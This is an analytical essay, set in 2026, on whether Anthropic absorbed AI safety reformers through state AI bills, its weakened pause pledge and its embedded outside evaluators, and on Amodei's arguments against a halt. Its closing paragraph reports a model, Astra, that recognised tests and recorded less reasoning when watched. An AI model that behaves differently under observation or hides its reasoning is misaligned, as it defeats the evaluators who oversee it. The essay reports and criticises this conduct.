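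Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role and some of the work but keeps the decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it gives real power, usually quietly, to people who are strong enough to hurt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority did both. It gave local farmers' associations a role and gave influence to established farm interests, which used it to change what the agency did. Among other changes, the agency gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Co-optation can therefore change the organisation that practises it, so anyone who accuses Anthropic of it should say how much power the critics got.

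Another sociologist, William Gamson, studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he sorted their results into four outcomes, based on whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for its cause and whether the people it spoke for won new advantages.

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
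|---|---|---|
| Accepted as legitimate | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| Not accepted | Pre-emption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

Co-optation was the rarest outcome Gamson found. Of the 25 groups whose opponents accepted them, 20 also won something, so it isn't a bad sign in itself when AI developers invite reformers to meetings. But Gamson scored each group after its challenge was over. The dispute about AI is still going on, and reformers can later lose a concession that at first looks like a victory.

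### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the backing of several advocacy groups, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and give "reasonable assurance" that the models wouldn't cause a catastrophe. It would also have created a state agency to oversee the developers and let the state sue a careless one before anyone was hurt.

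Anthropic replied in July 2024 with a letter offering support if legislators amended the bill. It wanted California to stop deciding which precautions companies should take and to hold them responsible for "actual catastrophes" instead. It also opposed the new agency, arguing that officials with no experience building frontier models might do harm. It said AI safety was too young a field to have established best practices. As an example, the company said that applying its own Responsible Scaling Policy to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities.

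Legislators made many of these changes. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who published a long case against Anthropic in late 2025, counts nine requests in the July letter and says the final bill met five fully and three partly. In an August letter, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

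Samin believes Anthropic was trying to kill the bill while appearing to favour it. He points out that some of the company's amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wanted to focus the bill on frontier safety, and that the version then under consideration could make America less competitive.

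Samin also makes the smaller point that the August letter didn't announce support in its subject line. He says the California governor's staff won't file a letter as support unless the subject line says so, and the July letter shows that Anthropic knew the convention. In his view, the omission let the company tell its investor Amazon that it hadn't backed the bill and tell its employees that it had. Anyone can check the subject line, but Samin infers the motive, and some of his other claims about the lobbying rely on unnamed sources.

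By Gamson's questions, SB 1047 looks like co-optation, because Anthropic negotiated with the reformers and they ended up with no law. But Newsom vetoed the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it. Samin grants that the other companies behaved worse, and that Anthropic's second letter undercut the claim that the bill would ruin the industry. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed it if Anthropic had supported it outright. The amendments are better evidence of co-optation. To win over critics, the bill's supporters gave up the new agency and most of the state's power to sue before a disaster, and they got only a lukewarm letter from Anthropic.

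By November 2026 Amodei was asking for much of what his company had opposed in 2024, including an agency that could stop a dangerous model before it did harm. His argument that an early law might have missed the real dangers is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to an agency, which could have written the rules later as the risks became clearer. If California had set one up in 2024, the agency would by now have had about two years to hire people and learn.

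### The disclosure laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including failures to follow their own frameworks.

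In 2024, Wiener and his allies asked for developers to have a duty to take care that their models don't cause catastrophes. They got a duty for developers to describe how they intend to prevent catastrophes. By Gamson's test this is still a full response, because legislators and companies accepted the reformers and the public gained something, and his scheme has no separate category for groups that get only part of what they asked for.

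The disclosures are somewhat useful. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says developers' risk reports often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies, alarming, or both. But the fines cover the framework a developer publishes under the law, so any promise that appears only in Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy is probably still voluntary.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of them transparency laws. His claim omits that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in June 2025 that RAISE could bring multi-million dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" and called this a real risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which small companies don't have, and Samin calls Clark's statement false.

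New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic could consistently have disliked the first version and supported the second, but it would then have been supporting a disclosure law from which the reformers' stronger demand had already been removed.

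Samin sees a pattern here, and quotes a 2025 article in which Amodei argued that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". But Amodei wrote the article mainly to oppose a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering. The ban would have threatened all three disclosure laws, and fighting it put him on the reformers' side against much of his industry. It's hard to see why a company that only wanted to keep regulators away would have opposed the ban.

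### The pledge to pause

In October 2023, about six months after the open letter calling for a pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published a defence of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Under such a policy, a developer would test its models as they grew more capable and stop if its safeguards weren't good enough for what it found. Anthropic also promised in its policy at that time to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. In March 2024, Hubinger wrote that the company would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP".

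Anthropic then loosened the policy several times. According to Samin, the company removed the promise to plan for a pause from later versions without announcing it. In October 2024 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below, which it acknowledged only in the change log of a later version.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed its security rules about a week before they first applied to one of its models. The original rules required protection against employees who might steal a model. The new ones made an exception for employees with access to "systems that process model weights" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because the company hadn't explained the phrase and outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had such access. He welcomed the protections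 Anthropic did introduce, but objected to a company quietly lowering a standard just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back development for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The rationale for the exception is sensible, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but that was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. A company is most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards when the race is close, so the exception applies in the situation where the pledge would have mattered most.

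Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, arguing that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never adopt a strict one. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change than developers have given, especially when a release is pending. The original idea was that everyone would agree in advance what a developer must do if a given danger appeared, and he thinks developers have shown they can't stick to such agreements.

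This difficulty arose in practice in the second half of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR can publish its assessment, but it can't make Anthropic act on it.

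The 2023 pledge depended on test results, whereas Amodei's remaining promise, to stop if safe AI proves impossible, depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if safe development were impossible, or why he thinks he would then stop.

Samin also describes an unwritten promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, and the blogger Gwern Branwen had the same impression after a conversation in 2022. Both thought the company would release only models weaker than its rivals' best. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as a new frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. The disagreement can't be settled without a written text, but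 when several people independently misunderstand a promise in the same way, whoever made it is probably partly to blame.

In his November essay, Amodei responds to complaints like these in general terms. He concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes", but maintains that it has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to follow its mission. That may be true, but the pledge to pause is still gone. Of all the cases here, this one best fits the charge of absorption. One of Anthropic's safety leads presented the policy as a better version of what the pause campaigners wanted, which gave some people who might have pressed for a binding pause a reason to settle for it. Anthropic may well have meant the pledge when it made it, but the campaigners now have neither a law requiring a pause nor the company's promise.

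### Evaluators inside the company

Critics had asked for outside inspection of Anthropic long before Amodei promised it. They wanted the company to give METR early access to new models and let it publish its findings. One employee replied that no outside group could yet carry out a proper audit. METR partly agreed, because its early work with developers had been confidential and it had lacked the access a real evaluation needs. It also worried that the public would wrongly think it was supervising the companies.

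When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

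Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. By 8 October, the company had become more flexible, according to one of Reuters' sources. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for such work, among them protection from retaliation.

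Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, sets out the terms of METR's access to the company. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

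| Tier | What evaluators can see | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | As in the second tier | METR |

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The first two limits are compatible with "employee-like" access, since many employees can't see that material either. Architecture matters more for safety, because changing it can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In December Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but wrote that developers, including Anthropic, weren't delivering full employee-like access. He attributes this mostly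 to trade secrets, which make access burdensome and awkward even for a well-meaning company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much a company can withhold for that reason. According to METR, its evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The main finding was that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

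Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied, "We redacted a lot". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explains that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work.

The report isn't a fair test of the October terms. McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, and under its rules Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. But the same problem will come up under those terms, because the facts that explain why AI is improving faster are useful both to competitors and to anyone trying to judge the danger.

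Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the arrangement can't work without government backing. He points out that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf bases his argument on pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees doing similar work beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he argues, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. Under Anthropic's own rules, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and METR has long said that it takes no payment from developers for its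 evaluations. These policies address evaluators' current financial ties, but not their hopes of a future job at the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

There is some evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also said they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

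METR has still been willing to embarrass Anthropic, which makes Arthur Andersen a poor comparison. In May 2026 it published a review arguing that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access.

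So far, embedded evaluation is formal co-optation in Selznick's sense, because outsiders do some of the work but the company still makes the decisions. The outsiders' one real power is that they can publish unfavorable findings. Amodei's November proposals would legally require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, which would answer much of Karpf's objection. Until Congress passes a similar requirement, Anthropic could withdraw access after a report it disliked.

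Karpf is less accurate when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf is more convincing when he suspects that Amodei favours legal requirements that Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share offering. A power to block models would apply to Anthropic as well, but a company that helps to write the tests will probably find them easier to pass.

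### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also contains no instructions for how companies should conduct the evaluations.

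Reformers had wanted outside checks on every frontier developer, and the accord spread that idea well beyond Anthropic. But the accord also gave companies an easier standard to point to. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said it was fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

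The accord is therefore closer to co-optation than the disclosure laws are, at least for now. The companies accepted the principle of outside evaluation, but the public gained no enforceable right. Reformers probably lost nothing in 2026 by getting a voluntary agreement, because the administration opposed binding rules anyway. The accord may hurt them in 2027 if opponents of a law in the new Congress can argue that the companies have already agreed to what it would require. Amodei hasn't made that argument, and his November essay both cited the accord with approval and asked for legislation.

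### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by employees of the companies it sought to influence, asked for preparation so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. It did not ask anyone to stop or to slow down immediately. According to thezvi's August account, people then argued about both when slowing down would be prudent and whether preparing for it made sense.

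Amodei endorsed more than the letter asked for. By September he was saying that companies had to slow down, and by November Anthropic had delayed its next training run. The signatories were easily accepted as legitimate because the companies had hired them, and they got part of what they wanted within four months. On Gamson's scale, that is a full response.

But Amodei also gave the phrase a narrower meaning. The letter presented pacing the frontier as something to prepare for, and a signatory could hope that the preparations would make a halt possible, but his September essay explicitly excludes halting training from pacing. Some employees of these companies want a ban, and any of them who signed the letter as a first step towards stopping now see its title used for a policy of continuing more slowly.

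Critics outside the companies found pacing too weak for different reasons. In *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz discussed why modest prudence might not be enough to make very capable AI safe. Karpf objected to letting a company's chief executive set the speed, and would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively. Slowing down further would address Mowshowitz's objection but not Karpf's.

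### Did the reformers win?

Pressure on Anthropic rose during 2026, which suggests that it had not absorbed its critics. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter, evaluators organised to demand better terms, and two members of Congress proposed a ban. If Anthropic's concessions were a way of quieting critics, they worked badly, though perhaps the pressure would have been greater without them.

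Hiring the critics may even have strengthened them. Samin reports that Anthropic's leadership at first told staff that state regulation would create a terrible patchwork of rules, then softened its opposition to SB 1047 after employees objected. He takes this as evidence that the company did better than its rivals only because it had to keep its staff happy. If he's right, people who had joined because they worried about AI changed the company's policy on a bill. Selznick calls this informal co-optation, in which the people taken in gain real influence. Such influence gives reformers a reason to work there, but they lose that reason if they come to see the company's plans as their own.

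The reformers' best evidence of success is that Anthropic now argues for things it resisted two years ago. Absorption explains this poorly, because a company that wanted only the appearance of reform could have stopped at disclosure. New evidence of danger is a better explanation, as is pressure from employees and politicians. In either case, the company came to accept much of what the reformers had argued earlier.

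Reformers have been much more successful at winning arguments than at gaining power. As of December 2026, California can fine developers that break their own published frameworks, and METR can publish its findings, with redactions. No measure Anthropic has accepted so far lets an outsider stop one of its models. By withdrawing its pledge to pause, the company also showed that it will drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. The promise to admit evaluators has not yet come under that kind of pressure, which would probably come from the companies' fear of leaks to rivals.

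## How the case for a halt is set aside

A person who opposes an idea can argue against it, or can treat it as something sensible people don't need to discuss. The media scholar Daniel Hallin described this difference in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), his study of how American journalists covered Vietnam. He sorted opinions into three spheres according to how journalists handle them:

1. Consensus. Journalists assume that everybody agrees, so they don't look for an opposing view.
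2. Legitimate controversy. They report both sides and try to stay neutral, as they do with elections and bills in Congress.
3. Deviance. They leave the view out, mock it or expose it, because they think respectable people don't hold it.

The boundaries can move. Hallin found that reporters took opposition to the war more seriously once politicians in Washington disagreed about it.

Hallin's scheme doesn't fit Amodei exactly, because he can't keep a view out of the news by himself. But it suggests checking whether he answers the reasons for a halt or mostly describes the people who want one. His January passage on "doomerism" mostly describes people. In November he gave reasons, though he put the main ones into one 51-word sentence. The whole essay has more than 4,000 words, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

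### What halt advocates propose

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to sign a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems. MIRI's researchers set out a much more detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition in one sentence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both signed it.

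In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published another plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under this plan, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume | How anyone would check |
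|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, worldwide | When developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency, and tracking of AI chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a set amount of computing power, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When development can go on without catastrophic risk | Chip counts, inspected data centres, and monitoring of research |
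| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
| *Plan A* | Frontier AI research in the United States and China | After a couple of years, with safeguards in place | Mutual checks against cheating |

Checking compliance with a halt is possible in principle because a frontier model needs a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. Under MIRI's draft, governments would count the chips, move all but small clusters into declared sites, and let inspectors confirm what the chips are doing. The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thousandth of what the leading models use.

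A halt enforced by counting chips would work less well over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore wants to ban some research as well, but inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips. MIRI's researchers also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement to halt development.

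The *Statement on Superintelligence* is vaguer, because nobody knows who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus, and a stubborn minority might prevent one for decades. Scott Alexander describes a more definite arrangement in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue from March 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China would first build the means to carry out a pause. They would agree on red lines that start the pause and green lines that end it. People could keep using existing chatbots throughout.

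### Halts by one company, one country or everyone

Many arguments against a halt apply only to a halt of a certain scope. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades, from "SURA", his abbreviation for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. He thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival and that people should work hard to get one. But he opposes telling a careful company, or a country, to stop whether or not its rivals do.

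Although both men criticise "pausing", Alexander mostly agrees with Amodei about a halt by one company but disagrees with him about a halt by everyone. The table lists the premises and conclusion of each of Amodei's main arguments, along with the kind of halt it counts against.

| Premises | Conclusion | Counts against a halt by |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors can build powerful AI. A careful company among them lowers the total risk. | The careful company should keep building. | One company |
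| If democracies stop, authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. That must not happen. | Democracies should not stop. | One company or one country |
| AI could cure most major diseases and make people far richer. A halt would delay this or prevent it. | A halt is undesirable. | Anyone |
| A pause is worth only what researchers learn during it. Models in 2023 were too weak to teach them much. | A pause in 2023 made little sense. | Anyone, but only in 2023 |
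| The size of the risk depends on how people build AI. With the right choices it can be very small. | Nobody needs to stop. | Anyone |

### Others would build it anyway

Anthropic called its strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies focused on safety should be at the frontier. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, went further in a September 2026 piece titled "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira (2026) lists in the references of *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing*.

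Amodei is more moderate about this than Heck's title. In a footnote to his November essay, he says a company that isn't in the lead can still induce its rivals to behave better, though less powerfully. If that's right, the argument supports keeping a careful company in the field, but it is a weaker reason for that company to lead.

Alexander gives a better version of the argument for staying ahead. If there is no global pause, careful companies with a joint lead of six months can stop at the last moment and spend those months on safety research, using systems just short of superintelligence. A careful company that had quit years earlier would have no lead to use this way. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one while the race continues.

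The best reply comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one frontier company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. The company would move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would resume training if other companies didn't follow.

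A company that paused first would lose only the time it took to find out whether others followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that fits every company. Irving doesn't think the alternative, in which companies promise to pause if others do, is clearly simpler. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and he doubts that companies tend to do that. His own proposal partly shares this problem, since someone must decide whether a rival that stops large training runs but continues small experiments has really followed.

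Anthropic's training delay and its transfers of staff to safety work resemble the first half of Irving's proposal. But any extension depends on the company's own progress on safety, whereas Irving's pause would continue if rivals joined in. Much of the research also continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. To have much effect, a pause would have to cover small-scale research as well.

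The argument that other companies would build frontier AI anyway is a good one against a company stopping permanently, whatever its rivals do. It is much weaker against a trial halt of a few months, and it doesn't apply to a halt that also binds the other companies, because then they wouldn't be building it.

### Authoritarian states would not stop

In Alexander's dialogue about this argument, the supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement with China that both countries can check, and the opponent keeps answering that America can't stop alone. When readers complained that he had caricatured opponents of a pause, he replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections do exist, but that the public debate had mostly failed to reach them.

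Amodei's sentence in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", is open to the same criticism, because nobody would build it first under a halt that held. Mowshowitz also reads him as talking about a pause by the United States, or by Anthropic, that China doesn't join. Even against an American pause, the argument has limits, which Amodei seems to accept. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei says elsewhere in the essay that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the advantage is larger than Amodei does.

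A defender of Amodei can still say that China would never agree, or would cheat. Alexander offers some reasons for hope. China is behind, so it has more to gain from a freeze than the United States does, and low-level talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. He admits it isn't obvious that China would accept. Semafor's columnist compared *Plan A* to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

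Governments responded discouragingly to Amodei's September proposal, which was much milder than a halt. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. That complaint would be less plausible against a halt that bound both countries equally. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they don't refuse all cooperation.

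Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. The pause would use up some of the American lead before any agreement was reached. In return, Americans would learn whether the Chinese government is willing to stop, whereas Amodei assumes the answer.

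Amodei's own plan includes cooperation with authoritarian governments on safety, with checks on compliance. A ban on large training runs would probably be easier to verify than a limit on the rate of progress, because inspectors would only have to check whether any were happening. But countries would give up more under a ban, so they would be more tempted to cheat.

### The benefits are too great

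Amodei has personal reasons for wanting AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, even with a short delay, many people would die who could have been saved, and halt advocates should admit that.

Halt advocates usually reply that people would keep the AI they already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that if developers stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do now, and businesses would go on finding new uses for them. Kokotajlo's group likewise expects enormous growth during its proposed pause. This considerably reduces what people would lose in a halt, but some of the cures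 Amodei has in mind may need stronger models than today's.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much safety it buys and how far ahead one looks. Suppose powerful AI would bring steady benefits for *T* years if all went well, and that a catastrophe would wipe them out. A halt of *d* years reduces the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *q*. Counting only these benefits, the halt is worthwhile if

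(1 − q)(T − d) > (1 − p)T

With an invented risk of 25% and a halt of ten years, someone who counts the next 1,000 years should accept the halt if it brings the risk below about 24%. Someone who counts 100 years should accept it only if the risk falls below about 17%, and for someone who counts 40, a halt that removed the risk entirely would only break even. So two people can agree on all the odds and still disagree about a long halt. The formula leaves out the ordinary lives that a catastrophe would end, and including them would favour the halt.

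All this assumes that the halt ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a LessWrong user called wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. He says that AI's rapid progress is driven by investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on a long "AI winter". He thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Unlike the arguments about rivals, this one applies even if everyone halts.

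Matthew Barnett gave a different reason for the same worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). If developers must prove that a system is safe before they may continue, and the main fear is an AI that hides its intentions, they may never be able to prove it. Governments would then extend a temporary ban by default. People who fear for their jobs might also help keep it in place.

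Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, finds it strange to worry that a halt would last for ever. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, future people are unlikely to forget about it. Her reply works less well against the fear that a halt would last an extra fifty years, where the conditions for ending it matter a lot. Barnett's objection applies strongly to the 2025 statement's demand for scientific consensus, but much less to a pause with green lines (conditions for resuming) that both sides have agreed in advance.

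### A pause in 2023 would have had no use

Amodei says that people who wanted a pause in 2023 never had a good answer for what they would do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models couldn't yet act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception.

One answer is that governments could have used the time. They had no agency that understood frontier models and no way to check compliance with an international agreement, and officials don't need a capable model to start work on either. In their letter of July 2026, the employees complained that the world still lacked tools for slowing the whole frontier down. Three years of work on those tools would have been useful by then, even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment.

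Amodei may still be right about the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, which was very little time to create an agency or negotiate a treaty. But his argument no longer applies to a pause today. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight, so by his own reasoning researchers would have plenty to do.

He could answer that a slowdown is better than a stop because researchers would keep getting new models to study. Alexander's point about safety research on the brink of superintelligence supports this, since a month of study may be worth more at that stage than now. The strength of the argument depends on whether researchers are running out of things to learn from the models they have, and Amodei described what there is to learn from them as "almost endless".

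### AI can be built safely

In November Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this a belief in operational excellence, meaning that things will turn out fine if everyone does their job well and shows moderate caution. He agrees that this more or less works for today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same about much more powerful ones without arguing for it.

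Lifland disagrees mainly about time. He thinks that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is far too short for such a slowdown, so he thinks keeping the risk very low probably requires an international agreement. He notes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly, as if a domestic slowdown might be enough.

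Amodei's conclusion that nobody needs to stop does not follow from his premise that AI can be safe. He also needs to show that developers will make the right choices at their current speed, while racing one another. His call for pacing suggests that he doubts this about the industry as it is now.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, about authoritarian states, benefits and safety. All three are reasons not to want a halt, but none shows that one is infeasible, unless by the first he meant that authoritarian governments would refuse to take part.

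There are better reasons for calling a halt infeasible. The July letter's signatories pointed out that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist yet, and a verified halt would need many of the same tools. Amodei said in an interview that even his modest proposals had many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against them. But people can change these obstacles, at least in part. Governments can pay for research on verification, and some of that capital belongs to Anthropic's own investors.

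Calling a halt both infeasible and undesirable also makes the position harder to question. Someone who argues that a halt is desirable is told that it can't happen, and someone with a plan for making it happen is told that it isn't desirable. Amodei may not intend this, since anyone who believes both claims would naturally make both. Still, he once described a substantial slowdown as untenable and now campaigns for a slowdown, so his judgements of feasibility can change within a year.

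### The promise to stop

The sentence ends with a promise in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In context, this means Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

That condition is very hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic's researchers concluded that safe superintelligence was achievable but would take twenty years. Building it in two would then be reckless, but the promise wouldn't apply because safe AI would still be possible. Lifland already believes something close to this. Evidence that safety is difficult, expensive or slow might never lead to the belief that it's impossible.

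Anthropic would also be the one to judge whether to stop. Its status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some legal room to put its mission ahead of profit, but stopping would destroy much of the value shareholders paid for in November. Even honest people are slow to accept conclusions that would cost them that much.

The evidence might not be clear either. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This happened at another company, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. But if models come to behave well whenever they notice a test, a developer may never see the failure that would change its mind.

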